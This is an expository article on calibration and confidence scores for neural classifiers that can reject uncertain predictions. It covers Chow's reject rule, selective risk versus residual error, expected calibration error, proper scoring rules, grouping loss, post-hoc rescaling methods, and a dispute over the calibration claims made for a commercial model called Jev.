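# Calibration and confidence estimation for neural classifiers that can reject uncertain predictions

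## Confidence scores and the option to reject

A neural classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. An ordinary classifier outputs a class for every input, even when its best guess is poor. Classification with rejection, also known as selective classification, allows the program to withhold a prediction when its confidence score is too low. This score is a number attached to each prediction and meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Research on confidence estimation aims to improve these scores, and research on calibration examines whether, for example, predictions scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

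Rejection is useful for safety because a missing output is easier to detect than a wrong one. If a car's classifier misreads a stop sign, the rest of the car can't distinguish the error from a correct reading of another sign. It can detect a missing reading, and the car's designers can prepare for that case. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, give the example of a vehicle that consults GPS data or alerts the driver when its sign classifier is uncertain. In reliability engineering terms, rejection turns a content failure (a wrong output) into an omission failure (a missing one). Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier combined with such a mechanism a fail-controlled classifier. They argue that engineers should stop pursuing perfect accuracy and treat the classifier as an unreliable component that needs support. However, rejection also withholds some correct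 predictions, and a classifier that rejects everything is useless even though it makes no errors.

In a 1957 paper, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, proposed a reject channel for machines that read magnetic-ink characters on cheques and other business documents. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints that paper and Chow's 1970 sequel. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) applies the idea to diatoms, microscopic algae that biologists use to monitor water quality. A threshold on the score determines whether the program names a specimen or passes it to a taxonomist.

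### From an input to a score

A classification network computes its output in two stages, which *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes in standard notation. Most of the layers form a feature extractor, which turns the input, such as the pixel values of an image, into a list of numbers h, the features. The last layer then computes one number per class, called a logit, using z = Wh + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are learned in training. A logit can be any real number, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

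To obtain something that looks like probabilities, the network passes the logits through the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the sum, which makes the values add up to 1. For example, a sign classifier with the classes stop, yield and no entry might give an image the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 64.7. The softmax probabilities are therefore 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the classifier predicts stop.

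Calling these numbers probabilities is partly a convention. Softmax turns any three logits into three positive numbers that sum to 1, even when the image has no sign in it. The result also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all three keeps stop as the top class but raises its output from 0.84 to 0.98. Training does push the outputs towards the real class probabilities. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* that softmax is the function that recovers the class probabilities from ideal logits when the training objective is cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the outputs would therefore be correct, but how close a real network comes has to be measured.

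The most common confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of these numbers, which is 0.844 in the example. Two other scores use more of the output. The margin is the gap between the top two probabilities, here 0.844 − 0.114 = 0.73. The entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability. With natural logarithms, the example has an entropy of 0.52 out of a possible 1.10. High entropy means high uncertainty, so a system that uses this score rejects predictions whose entropy is above a threshold, rather than those that score below one.

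With two classes, all three scores rank predictions in the same order, because the top probability determines the other one. With three or more classes, they can disagree. For example, maximum softmax probability ranks the output (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) as more confident than (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The margin reverses that order, 0.21 against 0.32, because the first output has a strong runner-up. Entropy agrees with maximum softmax probability here (0.72 against 1.00), because the first output nearly rules out one class. If the outputs were true class probabilities, the chances of being right would be 0.60 and 0.55 regardless of how the remaining probability was divided, so maximum softmax probability would give the correct order. Any case for the margin or entropy therefore depends on the outputs being imperfect estimates of those probabilities.

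### The threshold and its four outcomes

The system accepts a prediction if its confidence score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Khokhar and colleagues illustrate this with three rejecting versions of one classifier that differ only in their thresholds: Alice (0.99), Bob (0.9) and Carl (0.7). When the classifier labels a piece of network traffic as normal with probability 0.91, Alice rejects the prediction, while Bob and Carl accept it.

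A prediction is right or wrong, and the system accepts or rejects it, so each input has four possible outcomes. Khokhar and colleagues write α for the original classifier's accuracy and ε = 1 − α for its error rate, and split each into accepted and rejected parts. The table gives their symbols, with counts from a worked example in brackets.

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
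| Accepted | αw (850) | εw (30) | 1 − φ (880) |
| Rejected | φc (50) | φm (70) | φ (120) |
| Sum | α (900) | ε (100) | 1 (1,000) |

In the worked case a classifier receives 1,000 inputs and gets 100 of them wrong. The rejection mechanism withholds 120 predictions, of which 70 are errors and 50 are right. That leaves 880 accepted predictions, 30 of them wrong. Three quantities describe the outcome:

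- Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the prediction: 1 − φ = 880/1,000 = 88%.
- The residual error rate is the share of all inputs that end in an accepted error: εw = 30/1,000 = 3%.
- Selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are errors: εw/(1 − φ) = 30/880 = 3.4%.

Khokhar and colleagues add two ratios that describe the rejections. The ε drop, φm/ε, is the share of errors that the mechanism rejects, here 70%. The φm ratio, φm/φ, is the share of rejected predictions that are errors, here 58%.

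The residual error rate equals the selective risk multiplied by the coverage. The two are nearly equal at high coverage, so they are easy to confuse, but confusing them at low coverage is a serious mistake. Suppose a system accepts only 100 of 1,000 predictions, and 30 of those are wrong. Its residual error rate is 3%, but 30% of the predictions it accepts are wrong. The residual error rate also falls when a system rejects predictions at random. If it rejects a random half of the predictions from a classifier with a 10% error rate, the residual error rate falls to 5%, while the selective risk stays at 10%.

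Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) use selective risk in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, whereas Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, uses the residual error rate, which counts accepted errors against all inputs. An engineer who wants to know how many misread signs to expect per million signs on the road needs the residual error rate. Someone deciding whether to trust an accepted prediction needs the selective risk. The biologists also need the selective risk, because the accepted labels become their record of which diatoms live in the water.

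Neither number settles which of two rejection mechanisms is better, since a mechanism can usually let through fewer errors by rejecting more predictions. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, identify some comparisons that can be settled without weighing errors against rejections. For example, a rival mechanism that also rejects 120 predictions but catches only 60 errors is worse. A rival that catches 80 errors by rejecting 200 predictions lets through ten fewer errors but withholds eighty more predictions, so it is better only if an accepted error is more than eight times as bad as a rejection. Condessa and colleagues also propose a single measure, classification quality, which counts accepted right predictions and rejected wrong ones as correct decisions. In the worked case it is (850 + 70)/1,000 = 92%, against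 90% for the classifier without rejection. The gain is small because the measure treats a needless rejection as being just as bad as an accepted error, even though an accepted error such as a misread stop sign can be much worse.

### Chow's rule

Chow's solution starts from the costs. In the 1957 paper every pairing of a true character with a decision has its own cost. A misreading costs more than a rejection, and a rejection costs more than a correct reading. Errors may differ among themselves: Chow remarks that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The optimal machine computes the expected cost of every available decision, with rejection among them, and takes the cheapest. (The same paper describes a simpler machine that rejects whenever the runner-up output exceeds a set fraction of the top one, an early relative of the margin.)

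When all errors have the same loss, the rule reduces to a threshold on p, the probability that the top class is right. Suppose an error has a loss of 100, a rejection 1 and a right prediction 0. Accepting the prediction then has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), while rejecting it always has a loss of 1. The system should therefore accept only when 100 × (1 − p) is at most 1, which means that p is at least 0.99. With an error loss of 10 the threshold would be 0.9, and with 1,000 it would be 0.999.

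Chow's paper of 1970 gives the general form. The system rejects when the largest class probability is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a right prediction) / (cost of an error − cost of a right prediction).

The same paper shows that the rule also limits errors. Every accepted prediction has a chance of error of at most t, so selective risk, the average over all accepted predictions, is also at most t. The residual error rate is therefore at most t times the coverage. Chow also shows that t is the marginal rate at which further rejections remove errors. Even an optimal system that already rejects everything below 0.99 must reject about a hundred more predictions to remove one more error, and the other ninety-nine would have been right.

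Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate without checking any labels. The theory makes the strong assumption that the probabilities are correct. If they are, adding up 1 − p over the accepted predictions gives the expected number of errors among them. Chow recommended this method because identifying errors usually required human inspection.

Chow's rule assumes true probabilities, but a network supplies only estimates. Suppose that an error costs 100, a rejection costs 1, and predictions with a score of 0.99 are right 95% of the time. The system then accepts these predictions at an expected cost of 5 each, although rejecting them would be cheaper. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds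 for the different classes. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data.

Chow's rule does not require exact probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that it depends only on which class is most probable and whether that class's probability exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, true values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They therefore avoid estimating probabilities altogether and train one yes-or-no classifier per class to detect whether that class's probability is above the threshold. A designer could also train a separate rejector alongside the classifier. However, Ni and colleagues found that with more than two classes, the natural training objectives they examined produce a rejector that fails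 to match Chow's rule even with unlimited data. The correct decision depends only on the largest class probability, but the trained rejector also reacts to how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. In their experiments, scores taken from the classifier's own output worked better.

### A threshold from measured data

Many applications have no usable costs. Franc and colleagues mention that errors and rejections can have costs in different physical units. For example, a designer might have to weigh injuries against minutes of delay. The designer can instead set a limit on errors and find the threshold by measurement on labelled inputs not used in training.

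Suppose the 1,000 predictions from the worked case are sorted from highest score to lowest, and the top 600 contain 3 errors, the top 700 contain 7 and the top 800 contain 16. If the limit on selective risk is 1%, the system can accept 700 predictions, and the threshold is the score of the 700th. It does not matter whether that score is 0.93 or 0.9997. Cubing every score would also cube the threshold, so the system would accept the same 700 predictions. With a fixed threshold of 0.99 computed from costs, however, cubing would lower a score of 0.995 to 0.985, and the system would reject that prediction. A threshold set on measured data therefore works with any scores that rank the predictions well, but the scores must be true probabilities if the threshold is computed from costs.

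Franc and colleagues prove the general version of this. They compare three ways to state the goal:

- minimise the total cost of errors and rejections;
- accept as many predictions as possible while selective risk stays under a limit;
- minimise selective risk while coverage stays above a minimum.

The optimal strategy has the same form for all three. It accepts inputs whose chance of error is below a cutoff and rejects those above it, choosing randomly at the cutoff itself if that is needed to meet a constraint exactly. Any score that ranks inputs by their chance of error is therefore sufficient, whatever its values.

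Chow's rule with t = 0.01 and a 1% limit on selective risk give different cutoffs. Chow's rule limits the chance of error of each accepted prediction, while the limit on selective risk applies only to the average. In the sorted list, the hundred predictions between rank 600 and rank 700 contain 4 errors, an error rate of 4%. The system accepts them under the selective risk limit because the 600 above them contain only 3 errors, which keeps the average at 1%. If an error costs 100 and a rejection costs 1, rejecting them would be better, because accepting 600 predictions costs 3 × 100 + 400 = 700 and accepting 700 costs 7 × 100 + 300 = 1,000. A designer who knows the costs and has labelled data can pick the cutoff with the lowest measured total, which again uses only the order of the predictions.

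The scores still have to rank predictions well. If they were random, the top 700 predictions would contain about 70 errors, and no cutoff would bring selective risk down to 1% except by luck. Researchers usually judge the ranking with a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cutoff.

Some published thresholds are not based on costs or a limit on errors. Khokhar and colleagues chose 0.8 for their experiments after looking at the results, because it gave a reasonable number of rejections. When the same threshold was applied to a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, it led to practically no rejections on any of three datasets, and the tree's error rates remained at 12.3%, 12.6% and 6.3%. A threshold chosen this way may work well for one classifier, but the resulting error rate is unknown until someone measures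 it.

### The argument for safety by rejection

The case for rejection as a safety measure can now take the form of an argument with five premises.

1. Wrong predictions mostly score lower than right ones.
2. Measurement on labelled data has tied the threshold to an error rate.
3. The inputs met in use resemble the inputs in that measurement.
4. Any added check fails on different inputs from the classifier.
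5. A rejection leads to a safe outcome.

Therefore accepted errors stay below a limit, and the surrounding system can handle the rest.

Without premise 1, the system could meet the limit only by rejecting correct predictions in the same proportion as errors, as in the random half above. Premise 2 supplies the measured figure, and a complete statement of the argument has to specify whether that figure is a selective risk or a residual error rate. The measurement covers only a particular set of labelled inputs, so premise 3 is needed to extend it to the inputs the system receives on the road or in the clinic.

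Premise 4 matters only where designers add another component, such as a safety wrapper, that inspects the classifier's inputs, outputs or internals and can block a prediction. Suppose the threshold leaves a residual error rate of 3%, and the wrapper catches nine in ten errors when tested on errors in general. The combined error rate is 0.3% if the wrapper's misses are independent of the classifier's, but it stays at 3% if the wrapper fails on exactly the inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

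Premise 5 does not affect the number of accepted errors, but that number is of little use if the premise is false. In the worked case, the surrounding system must handle 120 missing predictions in every 1,000, 50 of which would have been correct. A car can often brake when a prediction is missing, but aerospace systems cannot stop, as Khokhar and colleagues observe.

Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, so it does not guarantee that any particular prediction is correct. A selective risk of 1% over 700 accepted predictions means seven errors, all with scores above the threshold.

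## When a confidence score can be read as a probability

A threshold computed from costs relies on calibration, which means that at every score, the share of correct predictions equals that score. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so its score can't be checked on its own.

### Three definitions

When there are several classes, the network outputs a probability for each one. Researchers define calibration for the largest probability, for each probability separately, or for all of them jointly.

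- Calibration for the predicted class: P(prediction is right | top score = c) = c, for every score c.
- Class-wise calibration: P(true class is k | output for k = q) = q, for every class k and every value q.
- Calibration of the whole vector: P(true class is k | output vector = q) = qₖ, for every class k and every vector q.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) apply the definition to the predicted class and call this top-label calibration. According to the online textbook chapter *Model calibration*, most deep learning work does the same, because the top score determines whether a system accepts a prediction.

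A classifier can satisfy that definition and fail the other two. Suppose the sign classifier predicts stop for 100 images with scores (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and yield for another 100 with scores (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). It is right on 90 of the stop predictions and 70 of the yield predictions. In total, 160 of the 200 predictions are right, so the classifier is calibrated for the predicted class. But a score of 0.8 corresponds to 90% accuracy for stop and 70% for yield, so a single threshold that accepts these predictions lets through three times as many errors on yield as on stop.

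Class-wise calibration does not guarantee that the whole vector is right either. In the next example each output vector occurs on 100 images.

| Output (stop, yield, no entry) | Images that show each sign |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 70, 20, 10 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 50, 20, 30 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 50, 40, 10 |

The classifier gives stop a probability of 0.6 on 200 images, and 120 of those show a stop sign. It gives yield a probability of 0.3 on 200 images, and 60 of those show a yield sign. Every other probability in the table also matches the observed frequency. Yet 70% of the images with the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) show a stop sign.

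The definition of calibration a classifier must meet depends on its rejection rule. A single threshold on the top score requires only that the predicted class's score be calibrated. Separate thresholds per class require at least that this score be calibrated among the inputs assigned to each class. Chow's original rule, with a different loss for each kind of misclassification, requires the whole probability vector to be calibrated, because the expected loss of each decision depends on the probability of every class.

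### What calibration guarantees above a threshold

Let C be the top score, and let A be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the classifier is calibrated for the predicted class, then for any threshold t

A confidence score C can be read as a probability when it is calibrated, meaning that P(A = 1 | C) = C, where A = 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. If a classifier with calibrated scores rejects every prediction whose confidence is below t, the predictions it accepts are correct with probability at least t, because P(A = 1 | C ≥ t) = E[P(A = 1 | C) | C ≥ t] = E[C | C ≥ t] ≥ t.

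The accuracy of the accepted predictions is the average of the accuracies at each accepted score. Calibration makes the accuracy at each score equal to the score, so this average equals the mean accepted score. Every accepted score is at least the threshold t, so selective risk is at most 1 − t.

The mean accepted score is often well above the threshold. If a calibrated classifier scores 600 predictions at 0.998 and 100 at 0.98, a threshold of 0.98 gives an accuracy of 99.5% on accepted predictions. A designer with a 1% limit on selective risk could lower the threshold, without using labels, until the mean accepted score falls to 0.99. These calculations require calibration only for scores at or above the chosen threshold.

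Brom and Weigang prove a matching result for costs. If a classifier is calibrated for the predicted class and correct predictions have zero cost, Chow's threshold gives the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses only the top score. A rule that also used other information about the input could do better.

### Measuring calibration error

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same score, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean score, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

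ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

The table applies this to the 1,000 predictions from the earlier worked case, with scores added.

| Scores | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Mean score | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 600 | 597 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.0018 |
| 0.97–0.99 | 100 | 96 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 0.93–0.97 | 100 | 91 | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
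| 0.85–0.93 | 80 | 66 | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.075 | 0.0060 |
| below 0.85 | 120 | 50 | 0.417 | 0.650 | 0.233 | 0.0280 |

The ECE is 0.042. In every bin the mean score is higher than the accuracy, so the classifier is overconfident throughout.

The top bin matters most for safety but hardly affects the ECE. A mean score of 0.998 implies 1.2 errors in 600 predictions, but there are 3. A system with a threshold of 0.99 therefore accepts two and a half times as many errors as the scores imply, yet this adds only 0.0018 to the ECE. Two thirds of the ECE comes from the lowest bin, which the system rejects. An engineer who corrected only those low scores would cut the ECE to 0.014 without changing any accepted prediction.

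The choice of bins also affects the result. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 predictions scored 0.81, of which 91 are right, and 100 scored 0.89, of which 79 are right. Mean score and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 reveals a gap of 0.10 in each half, with lower accuracy at the higher score.

Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but hold fewer predictions, which inflates ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions scored 0.9, nine are right on average, but by chance it may be eight or ten, and the expected gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.07. With 1,000 predictions, the expected gap is 0.008. Because ECE uses absolute values, these chance gaps add up. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a test of a commercial model on medical questions, omits ECE for a set of 34 clinical cases because such estimates are unstable in small samples.

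One remedy is to put an equal number of predictions in each bin, which spreads out the crowded top of the scale. Ten bins of equal width, by contrast, would put at least 800 of the 1,000 predictions above into one bin. In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) keep the sign of each gap, so their measure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Consistency bands show how large a gap chance alone would produce in each bin. Calibration can also be checked without bins. Medical statisticians fit a logistic regression of the outcome on log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability, as Rafe and Das (2026) explain in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*. A calibrated model gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and one above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

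Researchers also compute ECE separately for each class. Ao and colleagues report an overall ECE of 2.2% for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, but a class-level average of 13.4%. However, they group images by true class, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high class-level ECE when images are grouped that way. Suppose a model predicts "no disease" with a score of 0.9 for 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have the disease. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the predictions are correct. Among the 100 sick patients, though, the accuracy is 0 and the mean score is 0.9. A test of calibration has to group predictions by the classifier's output, since the true class is unknown when the system decides whether to accept a prediction.

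### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each probability a penalty that depends on the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the true chance gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a prediction has a true chance of 0.8, a reported probability p has an expected penalty of

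0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p² = (p − 0.8)² + 0.16,

which is lowest at p = 0.8. The absolute difference is not proper. Its expected value is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1, so it rewards exaggeration.

The logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to the true class, is also strictly proper, and it penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. With two classes, the logarithmic penalty for a wrong prediction rises from 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 to 6.9 at 0.999, whereas the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.998. The cross-entropy objective is the logarithmic score averaged over the training data. Brom and Weigang point out that strict propriety is a property of the objective and does not guarantee calibration on new data.

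The Brier score splits into two parts. Let r(c) be the accuracy among predictions with score c. Then

E[(C − A)²] = E[(C − r(C))²] + E[r(C)(1 − r(C))].

The calibration part measures how far each score is from the accuracy of the predictions that receive it. The refinement part is small when the scores separate predictions into groups that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Rafe and Das trace this split to weather forecasting, where Murphy published it in 1973.

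If every prediction in the bin table had its bin's mean score, the calibration part would be 0.007 and the refinement part 0.056, for a Brier score of 0.063. A model that outputs 0.9 for every input and is right 90% of the time has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.09. The Brier score correctly ranks this model as worse than the classifier in the table, although the model is better by ECE, at 0 versus 0.042.

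Current models show the same conflict. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares models that choose among options written in text. Intern-Decision-2B has a lower ECE than SII-Decision-4B (0.021 against 0.084), but its Brier score is much worse (0.553 against 0.383) and it is right less often (56% of the time against 72%). A weak model can have a low ECE because it gives suitably low scores.

### Two hard cases

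The model that always outputs 0.9 meets all the conditions of the threshold result but is useless for rejection. With a threshold of 0.9 or less, the system accepts all 1,000 predictions, including the 100 errors. Any higher threshold rejects everything. We can use the score to predict the number of errors correctly, but not to identify which predictions are wrong. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* likewise explains that a calibrated model can be used to estimate average loss but is not necessarily useful for decisions about single inputs.

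Even a score that varies can hide large differences in the chance of being right. Suppose a classifier scores 690 images at 0.8. Of these, 500 show signs in daylight, where the classifier's true chance of being right is 0.99, and 190 show signs at night, where it is 0.3. The expected number of correct predictions is 495 + 57 = 552, which is 80% of 690. The score is calibrated, but it is wrong for every image in the group. The system treats a night image with a 70% chance of error the same as a daylight image with a 1% chance.

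Grouping loss is the name for this defect. It is the average squared difference between each input's true chance and the average chance among inputs with the same score. Here it is

(500/690) × (0.99 − 0.8)² + (190/690) × (0.3 − 0.8)² = 0.095.

The refinement part of the Brier score for this group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Grouping loss accounts for more than half of it, and the other 0.065 comes from uncertainty that remains even when the true chances are known. The survey *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-calibrated classifier as one that correctly quantifies the uncertainty of each prediction, but the formal definition requires less than that, as the night images show.

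ECE cannot detect grouping loss, because it averages over all inputs with similar scores. A researcher has to suspect a particular subgroup and measure calibration within it. Brom and Weigang did this for Laya, an open-weight model, using requests to a voice assistant in Portuguese. After correction, its ECE was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. Small samples inflate the second figure, though probably not by enough to explain a sevenfold difference. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires small gaps within every group on a list, but it does not cover groups left off the list.

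The person using a prediction may already know which subgroup the input belongs to. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, warns that calibrated predictions may not be enough for an expert who has information the model lacks. A driver who knows it is dark should trust the score of 0.8 less, but cannot tell from the score how much less.

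### Correcting the scale after training

Research on neural network calibration grew after a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2021) recounts that a 2005 study found small networks well calibrated on two-class tasks, whereas Guo and colleagues found that deep networks were not well calibrated and were often highly confident when wrong. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues reported that some newer image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Ao and colleagues then found that underconfidence was common, occurring in nine of thirteen ImageNet classifiers by their signed measure.

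Calibration also varies widely among current language models. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.184 for Google's small Gemma-4-E4B and 0.075 for a larger Qwen model. An engineer therefore can't assume even the direction of the error, and has to measure it on labelled inputs not used in training. The same kind of data can then be used to correct the scores.

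Platt scaling fits a logistic curve. It converts a score c to its logit, s = log(c/(1 − c)), and replaces the score with 1/(1 + exp(−(as + b))), choosing a and b to minimize the logarithmic penalty on the labelled data. With a = 0.47 and b = 0, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.80 and 0.99 becomes 0.90. The order of the scores stays the same as long as a is positive.

The correction therefore matters only when the threshold is a fixed number. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested both situations on altered images. When the threshold was set to accept 80% of unaltered inputs, Platt scaling changed no decision in any of 88 combinations of model and data source. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, it cut selective risk from 7.9% to 5.4% on one source. Raising the threshold on the original scores could have had the same effect.

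Temperature scaling divides every logit by its only parameter, T, before softmax. For the stop sign with logits 4, 2 and 1, T = 2 lowers the top score from 0.84 to 0.63, while T = 0.5 raises it to 0.98. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

To choose T, the engineer minimises the average logarithmic score on the labelled data. Brom and Weigang show that this average is a convex function of β = 1/T, with the derivative

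(1/n) Σᵢ (expected logit under the model's probabilities − logit of the true class).

At the best temperature T, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the model's probabilities. If the true-class average is lower, the model is overconfident and T must increase. If the model classifies every calibration example correctly, there is no best T, because lowering T always improves the fit and pushes all the confidence scores towards 1.

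In their experiments, the best temperature was 1.77 for one version of Laya, which was overconfident, and 0.40 for another, which was underconfident. Scaling with these temperatures lowered ECE from 0.110 to 0.045 for the first version and from 0.232 to 0.022 for the second. When the penalty for an error was ten times that for a rejection, scaling also lowered the overconfident version's average penalty per input from 0.99 to 0.79 at the theoretical threshold of 0.9. When the penalty for an error was 100 times that for a rejection, the average fell from 3.04 to 1.28 at a threshold of 0.99.

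Temperature scaling adjusts only one parameter, so it may not correct the highest confidence scores, where the strictest thresholds lie. For a third version of Laya, it reduced ECE but raised the average cost at the 100 to 1 ratio from 0.83 to 1.01, with five errors passing the threshold instead of one. Brom and Weigang call this result suggestive rather than established because it rests on so few errors, but it illustrates how a correction that improves calibration on average can make the accepted predictions worse.

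Histogram binning replaces each score with the measured accuracy of its bin. In the bin table, a score of 0.998 would become 0.995 and a score of 0.65 would become 0.417. The method can correct any shape of error, but all predictions in a bin get the same score, and a bin with few predictions gives an unreliable value.

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, assuming that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It starts with the sorted predictions and merges neighbouring groups whose accuracies are in the wrong order. If four equal groups have accuracies of 0.70, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.95, it merges the middle two at 0.825 and leaves the others unchanged. If the fifty highest-scoring labelled predictions are all correct, both isotonic regression and histogram binning give that group a score of exactly 1. A safety engineer should not take such a score literally, because fifty correct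 predictions do not prove that the next one will be correct.

Vector scaling corrects each class separately with its own multiplier and offset, replacing zₖ with wₖzₖ + bₖ. Dirichlet scaling lets every class affect every other by computing softmax(W log p + b), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and W is a K × K matrix. Both can change the predicted class. For 1,000 classes, temperature scaling fits 1 number, vector scaling 2,000 and Dirichlet scaling 1,001,000, so Dirichlet scaling needs much more data or strong restrictions on W.

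Class-specific corrections help when a network is overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others. On ImageNet, Ao and colleagues found that using a single temperature for all classes reduced EfficientNet's expected calibration error (ECE) only from 14.5% to 14.4%. Adjusting the temperature for each class according to its signed error reduced ECE to 1.4%.

### Calibration through training

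Other methods change the training. With three classes and a smoothing of 0.1, label smoothing changes the target for a stop sign from (1, 0, 0) to (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). This discourages very large logits, but it also changes what the scores mean. A network that matched these targets perfectly would never output more than 0.933, even for a sign it was certain to classify correctly, so a system with a threshold of 0.99 would reject every prediction.

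Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. An image that is 70% stop sign and 30% yield sign has a target of 0.7 for stop sign and 0.3 for yield sign. Focal loss multiplies the logarithmic penalty by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. With γ = 2 and p = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.01, so higher confidence on easy examples barely lowers the loss. Focal loss was designed for datasets with rare classes. It is not a strictly proper score, so the outputs that minimize it differ from the true probabilities.

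Singh and colleagues trained the same image network with label smoothing and with mixup. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, label smoothing cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 19.1% to 5.8% and mixup cut it to 6.9%, though both made the scores worse at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones. Methods that lower confidence help only to the extent that the network was overconfident. On the easier CIFAR-10, label smoothing raised ECE from 5.4% to 7.4%.

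Training for better rejection can also make ECE worse. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) used chest X-rays and patient records to predict 25 conditions in intensive care. Giving rare positive cases more weight during training more than doubled ECE, from 2.08 to 4.88, but improved performance across different levels of coverage from 0.705 to 0.764, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Temperature scaling lowered ECE slightly, to 1.97, but left performance at 0.705, so choosing between the two methods by ECE would have meant choosing the one that did not improve rejection.

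### The dispute over Jev

All the corrections above use data from some population of inputs, and the corrected scores can be miscalibrated on another. In the example with 500 daylight images and 190 night images, a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. In winter, the same system might receive equal numbers of both. The network and its scores are unchanged, but with 99% accuracy in daylight and 30% at night, the accuracy at 0.8 falls to (0.99 + 0.3)/2 = 64.5%. Only a score that equals the true chance of being right for each individual input would stay calibrated under every such change in the mix.

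Whether a confidence score can be read as a probability became a commercial dispute in September 2026, when TypeSafe released Jev. Given a text, a question and a list of possible answers, Jev returns a probability for each answer without training on the user's own data. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), promises that all answers come with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". Almeida explains calibration as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but that describes ranking, since cubing every score would preserve this property but not calibration.

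TypeSafe's documentation is more exact. Brom and Weigang quote it as saying that outcomes with probability 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time" and that such rates describe groups of predictions without guaranteeing any single answer. But the company has offered little evidence. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early research on Jev and similar models, reports that TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading language models. Jev's agreement with those models does not show how often its answers are right.

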